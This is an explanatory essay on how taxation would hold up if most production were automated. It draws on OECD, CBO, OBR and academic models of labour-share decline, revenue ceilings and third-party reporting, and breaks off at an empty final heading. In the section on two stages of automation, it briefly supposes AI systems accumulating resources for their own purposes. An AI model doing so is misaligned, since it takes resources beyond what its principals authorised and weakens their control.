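# Will states keep fiscal capacity when most production is automated?

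## What states tax today and what automation would change

Fiscal capacity is a state's ability to raise the revenue its policies require and to obtain the real resources, such as nurses, concrete and electricity, that the revenue has to buy. Most rich countries raise revenue largely from human work, by taxing wages, collecting social contributions from employers and employees, and taxing what people buy with their wages. If machines did most of the work, income that people now receive as pay would go to the machines' owners, and governments would have to tax that income to maintain their revenue.

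### The present revenue mix

A tax base is what a tax falls on, such as wages, spending, profits or a house. The most complete comparison of tax bases comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) puts members' average tax revenue at 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest on record, based on provisional data. Denmark collected 45.2%, the United States 25.6% and Mexico 18.3%. The table breaks down revenue by type of tax for the average member and three very different countries, counting all levels of government, in 2023, the latest year with full data.

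| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (%) | OECD average | United States | Germany | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 7.0 |
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 38.4 | 7.3 |
| Value added tax | 20.5 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 27.3 |
| Other consumption taxes | 10.8 | 16.6 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 32.4 |
| Property taxes | 5.1 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
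| Other | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 |

Personal income tax and social contributions bring in 49% of revenue in the average OECD member, and close to 65% in Germany and the United States. Some of that comes from dividends, rents and capital gains rather than work, because personal income tax covers those too. Consumption taxes bring in another 31% on average, and they also depend on work, because most households pay for what they buy out of wages. The largest consumption tax is value added tax (VAT), which every OECD member except the United States has. Businesses collect it at each step of production and reclaim what they paid on their own purchases, so the final buyer bears the tax.

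Colombia is an exception. It gets only about a seventh of its revenue from personal income tax and social contributions and almost a third from taxes on company profits, so a state can evidently run on a different mix. But Colombia's tax revenue is also smaller relative to GDP and less steady. It fell from 22.1% of GDP in 2023 to 19.9% in 2024, mostly because corporate tax receipts dropped.

The tax mix across OECD countries has changed little in decades, even as average tax revenue rose from 24.9% of GDP in 1965 to 33.7% in 2023. Many governments that have needed more money recently have sought it from labour. In a summary of the 2024 figures, the OECD (2025) reported that personal income tax revenue rose in 28 of 36 countries as governments raised effective tax rates on labour, and that social contributions grew as a share of GDP in 26.

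### How much US federal revenue comes from labour

The US federal government relies on taxing individuals more heavily than these averages suggest, because American sales and property taxes go mainly to states and localities. It collected $5,235 billion in revenue in fiscal year 2025, according to *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does budget analysis for the US Congress. Individual income taxes supplied $2,656 billion (51%) and payroll taxes, the American form of social contributions, $1,748 billion (33%). Corporate income taxes supplied $452 billion (9%) and customs duties $195 billion (4%).

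Receipts for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, reached a record $5.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Figures for parts of that year suggest that the mix shifted further towards individuals. Income and payroll taxes together rose 5% over the first seven months, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing CBO figures, reported that corporate tax receipts were down 23% from the previous year by early August.

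How much of this is a tax on labour depends on what one counts. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND, treat all individual income and payroll taxes as taxes on labour and arrive at 84% of federal revenue for 2024. That is too wide, since it includes the income tax that investors pay on dividends and capital gains. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, get about three quarters by excluding the tax on business and investment income, which they put at about a fifth of the individual income tax. Individual income taxes make up 49% of federal revenue by their count, so the part that falls on labour is about 39%, and payroll taxes add roughly 36%.

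Three quarters is the better figure, although it counts retirement income as labour income. That choice is defensible because a pension is largely deferred pay, but retired people drawing on savings would keep paying tax for years after employers stopped hiring. Federal revenue would therefore be somewhat less exposed to a sudden loss of jobs than the figure implies. On the other hand, the figure leaves out some business income that pays self-employed people for their own work, and it doesn't account for corporate tax's dependence on customers who have wages to spend.

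### Wages, normal returns and rents

Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to owners of capital. In a standard formula for output, Y = AK^α L^(1−α), K is the stock of capital, L the amount of labour and A the level of productivity. If workers and owners each receive what their contribution adds to output, the capital share is α and the labour share is 1 − α. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Y = AK, which describes an economy where machines make everything without labour.

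*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts the capital share of output, α, at about a third today. A tax on wages cannot raise more than the wages themselves, so its revenue as a share of output cannot exceed the labour share, 1 − α. That limit is now about two thirds, well above the 34% that the average OECD state collects from all its taxes. If α rose to 0.9, the limit would fall to 10%. The labour share has already fallen in recent decades, though economists dispute by how much.

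Capital income includes normal returns and economic rent. The normal return is the risk-adjusted return an investor needs before making an investment. Economic rent is income above what is needed for an activity to take place. Suppose an investor would build a data centre for a return of 8% a year, but earns 20% because no competitor can get a site with enough electricity. Then 8 percentage points are normal return and 12 are rent. The project would still be worth building if a tax took half of the 12 points, but a tax that cut into the 8 would stop it, along with every other project that earned only its normal return.

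For this reason, the usual advice in public finance is to tax rents heavily and leave the normal return untaxed. Korinek and Lockwood cite the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who disagree with the exemption and recommend taxing the normal return too. Taxing rents heavily is easier to accept in principle than to apply, because rents are hard to identify. Unimproved land is the textbook source of rent, and monopoly profits, radio spectrum and datasets that nobody else can assemble may be others. But a very high profit can also be the reward for a risky bet that succeeded, and the two look much the same from the outside.

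Existing corporate taxes already partly exempt the normal return, because companies can deduct interest and the depreciation of their equipment. US corporate tax receipts fell in 2026, which CBO attributed to expanded deductions for investment. Fortune noted that rising corporate income would otherwise have offset the decline. Corporate tax revenue can therefore shrink even when companies are profitable and investing heavily, which is a problem for a state that expects to replace taxes on wages with taxes on profits.

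### Two stages of automation

By late 2026 nobody had documented automation on the scale that would overturn these tax systems. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, saw no evidence of "massive-scale disruption" and only a weak case that AI was the main cause of slower hiring into entry-level office jobs. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) expect major changes to the US economy but call their nature, timing and size "highly uncertain".

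What would happen to taxes under mass automation is therefore something to reason out from assumptions. Korinek and Lockwood offer the clearest scheme for doing so. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company, which had no input into the work.) They assume that machines become able to do virtually all economically valuable work, and then distinguish two stages. In the post-labour stage, labour earns little but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. In the AGI-centred stage, AI systems both produce most output and absorb a growing share of it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means autonomous systems that outperform people at most paid work. Korinek and Lockwood give each of the three main taxes a role in each stage:

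| | Tax on labour income | Tax on consumption | Tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Post-labour stage | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| AGI-centred stage | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

Consumption taxes become the main taxes in the post-labour stage because they apply to spending however it is funded. Someone who lives on dividends or inherited wealth pays when they spend. If the rate stays constant, people have no tax reason to spend sooner or later, whereas a tax on the normal return discourages saving. Capital taxes remain as a supplement because people evade consumption taxes, the taxes cost money to administer, and households can avoid them by doing more for themselves instead of buying.

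This arrangement fails in the AGI-centred stage, because a tax on human spending raises little revenue when people don't buy most of what is produced. Korinek and Lockwood describe two ways this could happen. A handful of owners might consume as much as they want and reinvest the rest, or AI systems might accumulate resources for their own purposes. In both cases, output goes into more data centres and power plants. The state can then tax that output only by taxing capital directly, including the normal return, which economists would otherwise leave untaxed.

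The scheme also helps to sort proposed taxes on AI, most of which fall on compute or tokens. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI, held mostly as chips in data centres. A token is the unit of text or other data that a language model reads and writes, and companies usually bill for the use of a model by the token. A tax on compute is a tax on capital, so Korinek and Lockwood assign it mainly to the AGI-centred stage. A tax on tokens works as a consumption tax and suits the post-labour stage, provided that it falls only on use by consumers. If it also fell on businesses that use tokens to produce something else, it would raise the cost of production and discourage firms from adopting the technology.

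The table is best read as a set of limiting cases. "Irrelevant" describes the end point, and a tax on wages will yield something as long as people earn them. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that demand for some human-made goods and services may persist even when machines are very capable. Their model is also deliberately simple. It has a single country, with no borders for income to cross, and a planner who sets tax rates with everyone's welfare in mind. It shows which taxes such a planner would want, but not whether a real government could or would collect them.

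### Revenue, money and accountability

People who worry about the state in an automated economy tend to treat three separate questions as one. One of them is whether the state can raise revenue, which the two-stage scheme addresses. The answer depends on which tax bases remain, how easily officials can observe them, and whether their owners can move them abroad.

Another question is whether people will accept the state's money. In fiscal 2026 the US government spent $7.40 trillion and, as BNN Bloomberg reported, ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion, more than a quarter of its outlays. It could spend more than it collected because lenders and suppliers were willing to take dollars. One theory of why they are willing, chartalism, holds that state money has value chiefly because the state demands it in payment of taxes. If so, a collapse in the number of people who owe tax could weaken a currency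 even where the treasury had no trouble paying its bills. But the currency may keep its value for other reasons as tax revenue falls if the theory is wrong or only partly right.

Automation may also change whom the government answers to. Fiscal sociology, the study of how a state's funding shapes its institutions and its relations with society, starts from the observation that rulers have had to bargain with those who fund them. A government funded by dividends from AI companies, or by a levy on a few owners of data centres, might have plenty of revenue and a sound currency but much less reason than today's governments to care what the rest of the population wanted.

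## How revenue changes when the wage share falls

A state's tax revenue as a share of output is the sum of each tax rate multiplied by the share of output that its base makes up. For a state with one tax each on labour income, capital income and consumption:

R/Y = τ_L × (wL/Y) + τ_K × (rK/Y) + τ_C × (C/Y)

Here R is revenue, Y is output, wL is total pay, rK is the income of capital owners, C is consumer spending, and each τ is an average tax rate. The equation is true by definition, so it shows what the effect of automation on revenue depends on, but not whether revenue will fall. When workers' pay falls as a share of output, most of the difference goes to owners of capital. For each dollar that shifts, the first two terms together change by about the difference between τ_L and τ_K. The third term may also shrink, because owners of capital tend to be rich and rich households save a larger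 share of their income.

### The gap between tax rates

*Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), includes a scenario in which AI pushes wages and salaries down from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 20% in 2075-76, while profits rise and total GDP stays the same. The OBR uses average effective tax rates of 46% on wages and 27% on profits. At those rates, the state would lose 9.2% of GDP in tax on wages (46% of 20 points) and recover 5.4% in tax on profits (27% of 20 points). The net loss of 3.8% of GDP is in line with the OBR's own result that tax falls from about 38% of GDP to under 35%.

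That is a modest loss for a halving of the wage share, but it will stay modest only if existing taxes reach all of the new profits. The OBR warns that they may not, particularly if the gains arise offshore.

Economists disagree about whether the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that the two bear roughly similar burdens. Michel cites a Treasury estimate that federal taxes take 17% of labour income on average, and puts average effective rates on investment mostly between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo instead estimate rates of about 25% on labour and 5% on equipment and software. Michel rejects their estimate as a misreading of how deductions work over time.

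The effect on revenue depends largely on the type of capital income. Dynan and colleagues assume a federal tax rate of about 10% on new investments that earn only the normal return, based on CBO estimates of roughly 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings. For economic rents and income from existing assets, they get 28% by combining the 21% corporate tax with an effective 9% tax on shareholders' gains. They assume AI's capital income will be split equally between the two categories, which gives an average rate of 19%, and then lower this to 15% to allow for evasion.

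The richest fifth of US households, who would receive most of this income, pay an average federal rate of 25.9%. So a shift from wages to profits would substantially reduce US government revenue if AI companies earned ordinary returns on a very large stock of chips, but it might not reduce revenue at all if their profits were mostly monopoly rents.

### A ceiling on what labour taxes can raise

A government could respond to a falling wage share by taxing wages more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood work out how far that can go. With output again given by Y = AK^α L^(1−α), they assume that people work less as the tax rate τ on wages rises:

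L = L₀(1 − τ)^ε

L₀ is the labour people would supply if wages were untaxed, and ε is the elasticity of labour supply, which measures how strongly hours worked respond to take-home pay. With ε = 0.5, a tax that takes 10% of pay reduces hours by about 5%.

When people work fewer hours, output falls by a smaller proportion, since the machines are still there and each remaining hour becomes more productive. Output varies with L^(1−α), so total pay varies with (1 − τ)^(ε(1−α)). Revenue is the rate times total pay, and is therefore proportional to:

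τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1−α))

Raising τ increases the first factor and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rate that brings in the most money, τ* = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by labour's share of output, 1 − α, gives the ceiling:

Maximum labour-tax revenue / Y = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

The table works this out for ε = 0.5. A capital share of 0.35 is close to today's.

| Capital share α | Rate that raises most revenue | Ceiling, as share of output |
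|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 75% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 1.0% |

As workers matter less to production, the revenue-maximising tax rate on wages rises towards 100%, because the hours they withdraw hardly affect output. But the most that these taxes can raise as a share of GDP still falls, because wages make up less of GDP. OECD governments now collect an average of about 17% of GDP from personal income tax and social contributions. With a labour supply elasticity of ε = 0.5, the maximum drops below that level once the labour share is under about 18%.

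The 49% in the first row is not a realistic target, because a 75% tax on wages would make output about 37% smaller in this model. The government would collect 49% of that smaller output, which is about 31% of what people would produce with no tax on wages. Korinek and Lockwood also hold the capital stock fixed. If owners instead cut back their machines in proportion to hours worked, the three ceilings would fall to about 43%, 6.7% and 0.7%.

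Economists disagree about the right value of ε, but the choice matters mainly at today's capital share. Doubling ε to 1 lowers the ceiling from 49% to 39% at that share, but only from 9.5% to 9.1% when α is 0.9. In a heavily automated economy, the small wage share limits revenue under any plausible assumption about how people respond to taxes.

### How much growth would make up the loss

These are all shares of output, and output may grow. If the tax rate on wages stays the same and the labour share halves, output has to double to keep labour-tax revenue unchanged. If the share falls from 65% to 10%, output has to grow 6.5 times, which takes about 95 years at 2% a year and 20 years at 10%. A fall from 65% to 1% requires output to grow 65 times. Korinek and Lockwood expect output to rise dramatically if AI can do nearly all work, but they leave open whether total labour earnings would rise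 or fall.

A milder fall in the wage share takes little extra growth to offset. In the OBR's scenario, GDP would need to be about a tenth larger by 2075-76 to make up for the lost tax in pounds, which requires just over 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 points a year to UK productivity growth, though only over the next decade.

Long (2026) runs a similar calculation for the United States in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. Long works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology. The calculation starts from a labour share of 57%, tax revenue of $4.7 trillion and a 17% tax rate on labour income. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion, the labour share would have to drop to about 52% within a year. For revenue to stay below that level, the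 share would have to keep falling, to roughly 21% by the tenth year.

Long's calculation is cautious in one respect, because it adds no tax on the profits that replace wages. But it sets a very low standard for success, which is that the government still collects $4.7 trillion after ten years. Long assumes that the economy grows by about 4% a year, including inflation, so that sum would buy much less by then. At Long's own tax rate, a fall in the labour share from 57% to 21% would reduce revenue by about 6 percentage points of GDP.

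Spending needs would probably rise too. People who lose their jobs need an income, and if everyone else is much richer, they may not accept one that only keeps pace with prices. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Even without mass automation, the OBR projects in its baseline that British public spending will rise from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 49% by 2075-76, with an ageing population one of the main causes.

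The OBR notes that AI could also make public services cheaper to provide. Governments employ many people, so a fall in the cost of their work would reduce spending as well as revenue. The savings would be greater for hospitals and tax offices than for pensions and benefits, which are cash payments to households.

### Robots, computers and tax revenue in Europe

The closest historical evidence comes from *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2022), which covers 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. It splits each country's revenue into taxes on labour, capital and goods, as in the equation above, and uses regressions to relate revenue to the spread of industrial robots and of information and communication technology (ICT). It also uses data on individual industries to help trace the effects back to employment, wages and output.

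Before 2008, countries that adopted more robots saw lower total tax revenue and lower income from both labour and capital. Their revenue also shifted from taxes on capital towards taxes on goods. After 2008 the effect of robots disappeared. Information and communication technology (ICT) had no detectable effect on total revenue in either period. Until 2007 it was associated with lower employment but higher wages and total labour income, so the tax mix moved towards labour, whereas people now fear that AI will move it away from labour.

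Across all 19 countries, tax revenue averaged 36.4% of GDP in 1995 and 37% in 2016, so two decades of automation did little visible damage to the overall tax base. Hötte and colleagues conclude that worries about public finances look short-sighted when based only on a technology's early phase.

This evidence is an uncertain guide to the effects of AI. The later period coincides with the financial crisis, which makes any effect of technology harder to isolate, although Hötte and colleagues ran checks for this. More importantly, robots and computers replaced people in some tasks but created work in others, and the researchers credit the new jobs with offsetting the early losses. Under mass automation, machines would do most of the new jobs too, and no European country came close to that between 1995 and 2016.

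### What budget forecasters expect

CBO's latest projections assume that AI will add only 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the coming decade. They show US federal debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues added four scenarios with larger AI effects to that baseline, keeping tax and spending policy largely unchanged.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Workers displaced | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
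|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | – | – | – | 175 |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| Greater inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, through pay and capital | 126 |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, through pay and capital | 126 |
| Gains to capital, permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126 |

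In the last three rows, the scenarios end with the same level of debt, even though productivity growth rises by twice as much in the last one. Dynan and colleagues calculate that the faster growth would lower debt by 94 points of GDP if the richest fifth paid their usual 25.9% on the extra income. Debt falls by only 49 points because all the extra income goes to capital, which they assume is taxed at 15%. The shift to capital therefore cancels almost half of the improvement from growth. These results do not support the claim in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel's commentary for the Tax Policy Center, that debt falls most when income shifts from labour to capital. Their conclusion that the taxation of capital income in general matters more to the debt than any special tax on AI is better supported.

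When the gains are shared, debt falls by 39 points, but only 2 of those points come from higher tax revenue relative to GDP. Another 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices and not with productivity. Dynan and colleagues suspect that part of this saving is illusory, because Congress has in the past kept most categories of spending roughly stable relative to GDP. The rest of the fall comes from a larger GDP relative to existing debt, after allowing for higher interest rates.

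Even the most disruptive of these scenarios is far from mass automation. In it, GDP ends up 35% higher and all of the gain goes to capital, so a labour share that began at two thirds would end at about half.

Other forecasts also show that growth would help the budget but labour-market disruption would offset much of the gain. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual US deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. Five side effects could undo more than half of that reduction, including a shift towards lightly taxed capital income, higher interest rates and the cost of paying pensions to people who live longer. According to Third Way, a US think tank, the Budget Lab at Yale expects AI to reduce the deficit by 1.6% of GDP under favourable assumptions, but by only 0.8% after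 allowing for labour-market effects. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports the Budget Lab's projection that debt would reach 112% of GDP with an AI surge and generous help for displaced workers, and 118% without a surge.

The most pessimistic estimates come from *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, in which Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated an average OECD country for the Windfall Trust. Over ten years, cumulative tax revenue is roughly flat in the best of their six scenarios and 15% lower in the worst. Including the cost of supporting displaced workers, the loss reaches 28%. These results are worse than those of the American studies partly because the simulation lets profits flow to AI companies abroad, where the average OECD country cannot tax them. The researchers stress that the results are not predictions.

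Governments would have little room to borrow to cover any revenue lost as the wage share falls. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026) puts global public debt at just under 94% of GDP in 2025 and projects that it will reach 100% by 2029.

### Whether the labour share is falling

Long's main argument is that the labour share will not fall far enough to matter for revenue. In the United States, it stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, through the arrival of computers and the internet, and fell by an average of about 0.1 percentage points a year. Workers who lost jobs to machines generally found other jobs, and Long sees little reason to expect AI to be different.

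The latest figures are less reassuring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share of output in US business outside farming at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 53.8% a year earlier, as Fortune reported in January, and about 65% in the early 1950s, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab. The one-year drop of 1.1 points is much smaller than the five points in Long's calculation, but about ten times the average pace Long describes. The two series measure the labour share differently, and the Bureau revises its figures, so one year's change deserves some caution.

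A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of US gross domestic income, also fell to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Michel reaches the opposite conclusion with a different measure. After subtracting taxes and depreciation from total income, Michel finds a labour share close to its long-run average of 69%. This is a reasonable way to ask whether owners are gaining at workers' expense, since money that a company spends on replacing worn-out equipment makes nobody richer. (Michel was writing in June, before the Bureau published its record lows for the second and third quarters.)

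Depreciation should stay in the calculation for tax revenue as a share of GDP, though, because companies deduct it from their taxable profits. If wages fall as a share of GDP because replacing chips and software every few years takes up a larger share, the state loses the tax on those wages and gains no taxable profit. Revenue could then fall relative to GDP even if the net labour share held steady.

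Michel also points out that workers can be better off even as their share declines, and recent data partly support this. In the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in US business rose at an annual rate of 2.8%, or 1.0% after inflation, while hours worked did not change. Total pay, the base for taxes on wages, therefore grew. Over the past year, output needed to rise only about 2% in dollar terms to offset the fall in the labour share.

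It is unclear how much AI has contributed to the decline in the labour share. The decline began decades ago, and GDN Online attributes it to forces such as weaker trade unions and globalisation. In the UK the share has stayed at around 55% of GDP since the mid-1980s, although British companies adopted much the same technology.

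## How employers make taxes collectable

The revenue formula in the previous section uses the tax rates that governments collect, which can be far below the rates in law. To collect an income tax, officials have to find out what each person earned and obtain the money. Employers do most of that work for taxes on wages. If machines replaced most employees, governments would need other ways to observe income and collect tax on it.

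### Withholding and third-party reporting

Employers who withhold tax deduct it from each paycheck and send it to the state, so employees never hold the money. Employers also report the wages they paid. This is called third-party reporting, because someone other than the taxpayer, typically an employer or bank, tells the tax authority what the taxpayer received. American employers send the same statement of earnings to the employee and the government, and officials look for tax returns that don't match it. In Denmark, the tax authority uses employers' figures to fill in the return itself.

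Researchers have firmly established that people evade much less tax on income that a third party reports. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites US estimates for 2006 that put evasion at 56% for personal income with little or no third-party reporting, and below 5% where reporting was substantial. In Denmark, evasion was close to zero on income that employers reported but 44.9% for the self-employed, according to *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, 2026).

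Employers do not always report wages truthfully. In *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll Tax Compliance*, Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías compared the wages that Mexican firms reported to the social security agency with the wages that workers reported in a household survey. Registered firms under-reported wages extensively, but larger firms complied better.

### Why a large firm cannot keep false books

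Kleven, Kreiner and Saez offer an explanation for the effect of size. In their model, a firm and its employees can agree to report less pay than they receive and share the tax they save. If they could all bind themselves to silence, they would report no pay and the state would collect no tax. But a large firm needs accurate records to operate, and many employees see them.

Suppose each employee has a small probability ε of exposing the true records, perhaps by mistake or after a quarrel with the boss. The probability that nobody does so is (1 − ε)^N. When someone does, the firm and its employees pay the evaded tax plus a fine, which is a fraction θ of that tax. The average cost of evading one dollar of tax is therefore:

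(1 + θ) × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Evasion stops paying when this cost reaches one dollar, which happens when (1 − ε)^N ≤ θ/(1 + θ). The table uses illustrative values of 1% for ε and 50% for θ.

| Employees who know the true records | Chance that someone exposes them | Average cost of evading $1 of tax |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $0.07 |
| 50 | 39% | $0.59 |
| 110 | 67% | $1.00 |
| 500 | 99% | $1.49 |

In this example, firms with 110 or more employees pay their taxes in full, even though the fine is moderate and the government audits only after a tip. If ε were 5%, 22 employees would be enough.

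Governments can also pay informants a share δ of everything the state recovers. An employee will then stay silent only if their own part of the evaded tax is at least δ of the total. Those parts add up to 100%, so if more than 1/δ people collude, at least one of them will gain by informing. The United States pays informants 15% to 30% in cases worth more than $2 million. By this formula, a 15% reward would be enough to break up any conspiracy of seven or more people. Kleven and colleagues caution that the real threshold is higher, because an informant may lose a job and fall out with colleagues.

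The same conditions make a firm with very few employees hard to tax. If five people know the true records, evading a dollar of tax costs seven cents on average. If an owner runs the machines alone, there is nobody to reward for a tip. Kleven and colleagues show that no scheme could then induce the owner to report truthfully if audits succeed only after a tip. Neither condition depends on turnover, so a company with five employees and $5 billion in sales would have as much reason to cheat as a café with five employees.

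The employees who know about the evasion may also be a small share of the total. In a variant of the model, employees know only whether the firm has falsified their own pay, so the firm hides the pay of a few of its highest earners, a negligible part of a large payroll. Kleven and colleagues think illegal corporate tax shelters work similarly, since a few accountants understand them and the sums are large. Most of an automated company's income would be profit, so this kind of evasion could affect most of it.

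### When small firms become productive

Kleven and colleagues also use the model to explain why taxes grew as economies developed. A firm can escape tax by staying small enough to keep its secret, but it then produces less per worker. It will grow and pay tax at rate τ only if it keeps at least as much per worker as it would by staying small. With x for output per worker, this means:

(1 − τ) × x_large ≥ x_small

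The highest tax rate the state can enforce is therefore 1 − x_small/x_large. If a firm small enough to cheat produces half as much per worker as a large one, the state can charge up to 50%. If it produces 90% as much, the limit is 10%.

Kleven and colleagues assume that new technology favours larger firms, so this limit rises with development. The historical record is consistent with this. In 14 advanced countries, taxes were typically less than 10% of GDP until about a century ago, then rose steeply before levelling off late in the twentieth century. The entire increase came from income taxes, payroll taxes and VAT, which rely on information from third parties.

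AI could reverse the assumption about technology by letting a few people with capable machines produce as much per head as a large company. Firms could then be productive and still hide income, so the highest enforceable tax rate in the formula would fall towards zero. Kleven and colleagues do not consider this case. The result follows from their equations, but only if employees remain the state's main source of information.

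### How employee jobs spread the income tax

Jensen (2022), in *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, provides the broadest evidence that income taxes depend on employee jobs. The data cover 100 countries, from poor to rich, with long series for the United States (1870–2010) and Mexico (1960–2010). Jensen compares the share of workers who are employees at each level of income with the exemption threshold, the income below which people owe no income tax.

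In the early stages of development, only people near the top of the income distribution pay income tax. As a country develops, employee jobs spread to people with lower incomes, and the exemption threshold moves down the distribution with them until the tax covers most workers.

It is well established that employee jobs and the tax base grow together. It is harder to show that one causes the other, because developing countries also acquire banks, better records and more capable officials. Jensen presents further evidence that the growth of employee jobs drives the expansion of the tax base. Mittra and colleagues, who include Jensen, call third-party reporting the key driver of a rise in tax revenue from 15% to 40% of GDP in many of today's rich countries.

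A state's capacity to collect taxes depends on more than information from employers. *No Taxation Without Administration* (Jensen and Weigel, 2026), a review of research on developing countries, argues that better-run tax offices and public acceptance of the state's right to tax can also raise it. A rich country that lost most of its employee jobs would still have its tax offices and registers, so its revenue would not necessarily fall to the level of a poor country's. Jensen's evidence comes from countries where employee jobs were spreading, so applying it to countries where they are disappearing is an inference.

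### What automation would take away

Tax collection could suffer well before machines do most of the work. If people who lose their jobs start working for themselves, their income moves from the category with the best compliance to the one with the worst. At the US evasion rates above, taxpayers declare more than $95 of every $100 in income that is well reported by third parties, but only $44 of every $100 that no third party reports.

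British figures also suggest that small firms are the hardest to tax. HMRC, the British tax authority, estimates that small businesses accounted for 62% of unpaid tax in 2024-25 (AJ Bell, *UK HMRC faced £59.2 billion shortfall from unpaid taxes in 2024-25*). These businesses have turnover below £10 million and typically fewer than 20 employees (TaxWatch, *Not just vape shops*, 2026). The estimates are uncertain. HMRC raised its figure for the previous year's shortfall from 5.3% of all tax due to 6%, according to ICAEW (2026), a professional body for accountants.

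Random audits of Danish firms in 2007 found the same pattern. Detected evasion was 4.7% of revenue among firms with no employees and much lower among those with more than 20. But today, firms with more employees usually also have more sales, more lenders and more complicated accounts. Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not established which of these matters most. The answer is important for automated companies, which could have very large sales and hardly any staff.

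Automation would also change the form in which people receive income. A wage is a payment from a known payer on a known date, so the payer can deduct tax from it. When a company keeps its profit, its owners gain through a higher share price instead of a payment. Most income taxes apply to that gain only when the owner sells, so until then there is no payment to withhold tax from. This delay is legal, so better detection of tax evasion would not shorten it. A government could tax gains before a sale, but it would have to value private companies whose shares have no market price.

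Some capital income is relatively easy to observe. Banks and investment funds report much of the interest and dividends they pay, and corporate tax applies to profit that a company retains. But rich owners' finances are more complicated than a payslip. According to the website Ross Martin, Britain's National Audit Office has warned that tax evasion and avoidance by wealthy people may be much higher than HMRC had thought.

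### What tax authorities could still see

The model's bleakest result, that a lone owner will never report truthfully, depends on the assumption that audits fail without an informant. This is reasonable for one cash business among millions, but not for a company that owns some of the world's largest data centres. If a handful of companies earned most of the income, a tax authority could station auditors at each one. Large businesses accounted for only 12% of the British tax gap for 2023-24, according to VATupdate's *HMRC published the annual report on tax gaps for 2023/24* (2025). But the tax gap covers only tax that is legally due, so it leaves out profits that companies lawfully book abroad.

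Outsiders can also do some of the monitoring once done by employees whom automation has replaced. Kleven and colleagues suggest that the people able to expose a company's false accounts could include shareholders, lenders and business partners, who all need accurate accounts. A company would find it hard to show one set of books to thousands of investors and another to the state. This protection is weaker for a private company that funds its own expansion.

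Sales of AI services leave records too. When a business rents computing power, the invoice records the provider's income, and the customer has a reason to report the purchase because the cost reduces its own tax. VAT gives customers the same reason to report. Even a one-person company that relies on AI would probably buy from a large provider and receive its income through a bank or payment company, and governments could require both to report these transactions. But when a company runs its own models on its own chips, there is no invoice, so officials would have to audit its internal token counts.

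Experience with electronic records is mixed. Mittra and colleagues note that firms in Peru reported over 5% more sales and purchases in the first year after the country introduced electronic invoices. In Uganda, buyers and sellers reported different amounts in 79% of the cases that researchers compared, and the tax authority had not noticed. Firms can also respond to closer scrutiny of one figure by making offsetting changes to others that are harder to verify, and Kleven and colleagues cite evidence that taxpayers did this in Ecuador. An AI company with fully visible sales could likewise overstate its costs.

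### AI in tax offices

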